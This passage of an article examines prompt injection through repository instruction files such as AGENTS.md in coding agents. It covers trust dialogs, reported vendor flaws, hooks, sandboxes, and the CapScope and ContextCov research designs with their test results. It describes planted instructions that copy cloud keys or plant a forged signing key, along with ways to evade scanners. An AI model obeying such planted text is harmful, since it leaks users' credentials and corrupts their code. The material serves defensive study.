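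Codex shows a dialog the first time someone runs it in a directory, and the user has to accept it or quit. PromptArmor calls the dialog misleading because it warns of prompt injection, but choosing "Yes, continue" also loads the project's configuration files, which can start programs. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex skips the `.codex/` folder, including its settings, hooks and command rules, in a project the user has marked as untrusted. The page does not list AGENTS.md among the files skipped. Help Net Security reported that Codex follows AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, which is true in effect for the dialog because a user who declines gets no session. A team that marks projects as untrusted in its settings can test whether Codex still follows AGENTS.md by adding a harmless instruction to the file.

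Claude Code's current dialog reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", with "Yes" already selected. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that an older version warned that the project's `.mcp.json` file could run code, and let the user trust the folder without starting its tool servers. According to Anthropic, those servers have their own approval prompt. But Adversa AI found that in version 2.1.129, a settings file in the same repository could approve them in advance.

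Gemini CLI gives the most information, but only to users who turn on its folder trust feature. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a dialog that lists the commands, tool servers, hooks, skills and changed settings in the project and flags dangerous ones. The user can trust the folder, trust its parent folder and everything in it, or refuse. If the user refuses, Gemini CLI still runs but ignores the project's settings, connects to no tool servers and asks before every tool call. Google doesn't list GEMINI.md among the items the dialog shows or that a refusal disables.

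Folder trust in these tools therefore mainly protects against settings that start programs. Snowflake, a data company, documents a stricter design for its CoCo Desktop, which keeps AGENTS.md instructions disabled until the user trusts the workspace. But adding a workspace to the tool's Agent Manager automatically marks it as trusted.

The check takes the user one keypress, but it has not always worked. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes a flaw that let a project run code before the user had answered, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.71. The check also needs someone to answer it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code skips it in non-interactive runs with the `-p` option, whereas Gemini CLI, if its trust feature is on, stops with an error unless someone has told it to skip the check.

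Answering yes to the trust prompt can run a repository's code immediately. In Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), this happened in both Codex and Claude Code before the user had typed a request. Datadog advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

### What one answer cannot settle

Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md contains an instruction to run `make test-payments` before each commit and, further down, a planted instruction to run a clean-up script that copies out the cloud keys. The trust dialog has a single question, which covers the whole folder. If the user says yes, both instructions load with the same authority. If the user refuses, the agent may load neither, or may not start at all.

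The answer also covers files added later, such as the AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. PromptArmor described this gap in Codex, and Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Claude Code has the same gap for settings files.

Codex now partly closes this gap for hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs, since version 0.129.0 it has kept a hash of each hook's definition (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) and skipped any new or changed hook until the user reviews it. A harness could do the same with instruction files, which would have flagged the one in the Downloads folder. But many of these files change often, so the harness would frequently ask for approval, and a developer who has to approve a harmless change every morning will probably stop reading the changes.

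A fingerprint also covers only the text it was made from. Codex's hook review doesn't cover the scripts that a hook runs. Similarly, somebody could change what `make test-payments` does without changing the line about it.

### Scanning the file before it loads

A harness can also scan instruction files and refuse to load any that look malicious. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, reportedly does this. Scanning doesn't interrupt the user unless it finds something. It works well for text hidden in Unicode Tags characters, which GitHub warns about only on its website.

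Malicious instructions in plain English are harder to detect, because legitimate files also contain many instructions to run commands. In Kao and colleagues' test, even GPT-4o, which did well on READMEs, missed most of the instructions planted in linked documents. An attacker can also reword a line until the scanner no longer flags it.

If a harness blocks a whole file because of a false alarm, the agent loses the team's legitimate rules. An attacker could trigger the block on purpose by adding a suspicious phrase to a file whose security rules they want removed. A harness that blocks a file should therefore tell the user rather than continue without it.

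### Approvals, sandboxes and hooks

Other defences act after the model has proposed an action, when the wording of the file no longer matters.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files but needs the user's approval to edit them or run most commands. Interactive terminal sessions now start in Auto mode instead, where a separate model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. This interrupts the user much less, but safety again depends on a model's judgement.

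Requiring a person to approve commands has limits too. The user sees `make test-payments` but not everything the command will run. Claude Code's file tools need approval to access files outside the project folder, but Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can.

Users can also forbid particular commands. Claude Code matches these rules against the command as written, so a rule against the download program `curl` doesn't stop a script that downloads the same file another way. Adversa AI advises against relying on command filters because the text they inspect may differ from what the shell runs.

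A sandbox avoids this problem by limiting what any command can reach. With network access off, the shop's planted script could not send the cloud keys anywhere, however the line was phrased. But a sandbox has to let the agent edit the project, so it can't prevent a bad edit. In NVIDIA's test, Codex had its internet access turned off and still added the five-minute pause. Turning off network access also blocks legitimate work that needs it, such as downloading a new package.

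A sandbox may also protect less than its settings suggest. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warns that as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration. Datadog Security Labs recommends opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, to limit what can be stolen if malicious code runs.

Hooks let a team enforce its own rules. In an example from OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex runs a script to check each shell command before executing it. The shop could use a hook to block any command that touches the live refunds table, regardless of the instructions in AGENTS.md.

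In OpenAI's example, the hook's script is in the repository's own `.codex/hooks/` folder, so someone who can edit the repository can also edit the check. Codex's hook review would not catch the edit. Keeping both the hook and its script in the user's home folder avoids this, and the hook then runs whether or not the user has trusted the project.

### CapScope, which keeps permissions outside the prompt

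*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a harness design that treats AGENTS.md, every other file in the repository and all command output as untrusted. The model may read these texts and even treat them as true, but they can't give it permission to do anything.

Permissions take the form of capabilities. Each capability combines an effect (read, write or execute) with a condition on the target, such as "files under `src/`" or "commands that begin with `pytest`". CapScope uses them as follows:

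1. Before opening any file, the harness sends a model the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary program code checks this prediction, converts it into capabilities and freezes them as a ceiling for the whole task. The harness stores them outside the prompt, so text that the agents read later cannot add to them.
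3. The main agent delegates parts of the work. It might use one agent to run the tests and another to edit the code, and it requests capabilities for each. The harness grants only those that fall within the ceiling, which means that every action the new capability allows must already be allowed by one in the ceiling.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks whether that particular agent has a capability that covers it. If not, it blocks the call and informs the model.

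The harness checks each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't extend to a second command chained to it.

In the paper's main example, test output contains a fake notice that a signing key has changed, with a new value to put in a source file. The attacker chose that value and could use it to forge logins. The agent that runs the tests reads the notice and tries to edit the file, but is blocked because it has no write capability. A single policy for the whole task would have allowed the edit, because another agent needs to write to the same folder to fix the bug.

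Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, using the model qwen3.5-flash in the open-source harness Pi. In each run, they planted an instruction to run a program or write a file that the repair didn't need in one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. They ran each combination of repair and place three times, which gave 75 runs for each way of setting permissions.

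| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list blocked familiar dangers such as `sudo` and access to password files. It made almost no difference because the planted actions were ordinary ones that no such list would include. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs.

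All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues write that an attack can still succeed if a capability is broader than the subtask needs, or if the planted text influences how the main agent describes the subtask and therefore which capabilities the new agent receives. The main agent normally reads AGENTS.md while planning, which would fit the second possibility, but it also reads the README and skill files then, and no attack through those files succeeded.

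The test planted the same instruction in all five places, so it also gives some evidence on whether an instruction file has more influence than other text. With one shared policy, the instruction succeeded in 11 of 15 runs from AGENTS.md, 7 of 15 from the README and 4 of 15 from test output. The difference between AGENTS.md and the README could easily be chance. The difference between AGENTS.md and test output is less likely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03, but this assumes independent runs, and these repeated the same five tasks). Even so, the model may not give AGENTS.md more weight, because the difference could also come from different agents reading the two texts or from the harness loading AGENTS.md automatically.

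The running time was longer partly because agents in 27 runs kept trying after a refusal. A user could have stopped them, but the tests ran without one. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction left out a permission the repair needed. Three others had passing tests but reached the time limit.

These are good results for a first test, but the system's own designers ran it, they used one model, and the attacks required an action outside the repair. An attacker who wanted to weaken a check in the refund code could plant an instruction for the agent that already has permission to edit that code. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that CapScope can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. They also point out that `pytest` runs code from the project, so a sandbox is still necessary.

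### ContextCov, which turns the file's rules into checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, instead assumes that the team wrote the file and wants the agent to obey it. ContextCov uses language models to split an instruction file into separate rules and write a program that checks each one. It keeps the headings above each rule, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project. Developers can read and edit the checks before using them.

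The instruction file for Visual Studio Code forbids the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov enforces this rule by putting a small program named `npm` where the shell will find it before the real one. (Datadog used the same trick to attack Claude Code, with a fake `git`.) If the agent tries the forbidden command, the program blocks it and returns the rule with a suggested alternative. Other checks examine code style or which modules import which. For rules that need judgement, a model gives a warning but doesn't block anything.

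Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-5.2 in the OpenCode harness. With ContextCov, the final code had no detected violations in 88.3% of tasks, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the AGENTS.md text in its prompt and 50.3% when a second model criticised the agent's work instead.

The comparison is biased towards ContextCov because the checks used for scoring had already given its agent up to five rounds of corrections. When Sharma had the critic model evaluate the finished code, it found no violations in 30.1% of ContextCov's results and 29.2% of those from the prompt alone. Sharma interprets this to mean that the critic flagged different problems. That may be right, but the 21-point gain still has no independent confirmation.

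The checks also raise false alarms. People reviewed 384 of the violations that ContextCov found in existing code, and about one in six wasn't a real violation. Sharma prefers to interpret unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere. This strictness didn't reduce overall success. Agents solved 172 tasks with the checks, compared with 159 with the prompt alone, although the extra rounds may account for some of the difference. The average run took 422 seconds with the checks, up from 328. A model wrote all the instruction files for the test from existing project documents, so they may have been easier to convert into checks than the files people write.

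ContextCov assumes that authorised maintainers wrote the instructions, so, as Sharma says, it is not a defence against attackers. If someone planted a rule against running the shop's security scanner, ContextCov could turn it into a check that blocks the scanner, leaving the agent less free to ignore the rule. The damage is limited because these checks can block commands but cannot start them.

### The problem of the test command

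No design can make AGENTS.md both fully useful and harmless. The shop's file lists `make test-payments` as the command that runs the payments tests. This line is useful only if it can cause the agent to run a command the user never typed, which is also what an attacker wants a planted line to do.

This problem arises in CapScope's first step, when a model predicts the necessary commands without access to the contents of AGENTS.md. The file's instruction to use `make test-payments` is therefore unavailable to the model, though it might guess the command from the presence of a Makefile. If it predicts `pytest` instead, the harness will block the correct command unless the user approves it. The five repairs in the experiment all used `pytest`, an easy guess for a Python project, so they hardly tested whether the model can predict project-specific commands.

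As a reasonable compromise, the user can approve `make test-payments` once, in settings outside the repository. AGENTS.md can then specify when to run the tests but can't authorise any other command. An attacker who can edit the Makefile or the tests could still change what the approved command does, as the poisoned test files in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did, so the command also needs to run in a sandbox.

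### Configuration, advice or untrusted data

In answering security reports, vendors treat a trusted folder's files as configuration that the user has accepted. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic considers trusting a folder to be consent to the project's full configuration. OpenAI gave PromptArmor a similar answer. The best argument for this view is that someone who runs a project's tests already trusts its authors with more control than AGENTS.md could give them. Sharma accepts the same premise and concludes that organisations should review AGENTS.md as strictly as the files that control their automated builds. Backslash Security also recommends auditing it like a Makefile, but calls it an untrusted artifact. Adversa AI objects that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are consenting to, though it doesn't dispute where Anthropic draws the boundary. The argument about running tests is weakest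 for a file that arrives without a project, such as one in a Downloads folder.

Anthropic's manual treats the text of CLAUDE.md as advice, and Anthropic puts any rule that must always hold in settings that the harness enforces. Duke University makes the same distinction between Codex's "hard runtime controls" and the natural language of AGENTS.md. This is consistent with Anthropic's view of trusted folders, which concerns settings more than prose. Many project rules need judgement, and an agent is more useful if it can depart from an outdated rule. But the word "advice" suggests that the agent weighs each line, whereas Xu and Wu's agents usually just followed the file.

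Bouras and colleagues treat the file as untrusted data. They argue that any contributor may have written it, that the harness can't determine who did, and that a defence shouldn't rely on the model to detect an attack. This is the safest choice for a stranger's repository. For a team's own project, this approach takes longer, and the user may have to approve commands that the file already names.

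A harness can combine these views by letting the file influence which permitted actions the agent takes without letting it change the agent's permissions. Vendors already apply this rule to some settings. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists keys that a project's configuration can't override, including the one that sets the address to which Codex sends its requests. Adversa AI reports that Anthropic stopped accepting a redirected address from project settings in January 2026, but as of version 2.1.129 a project's settings could still approve tool calls in advance.
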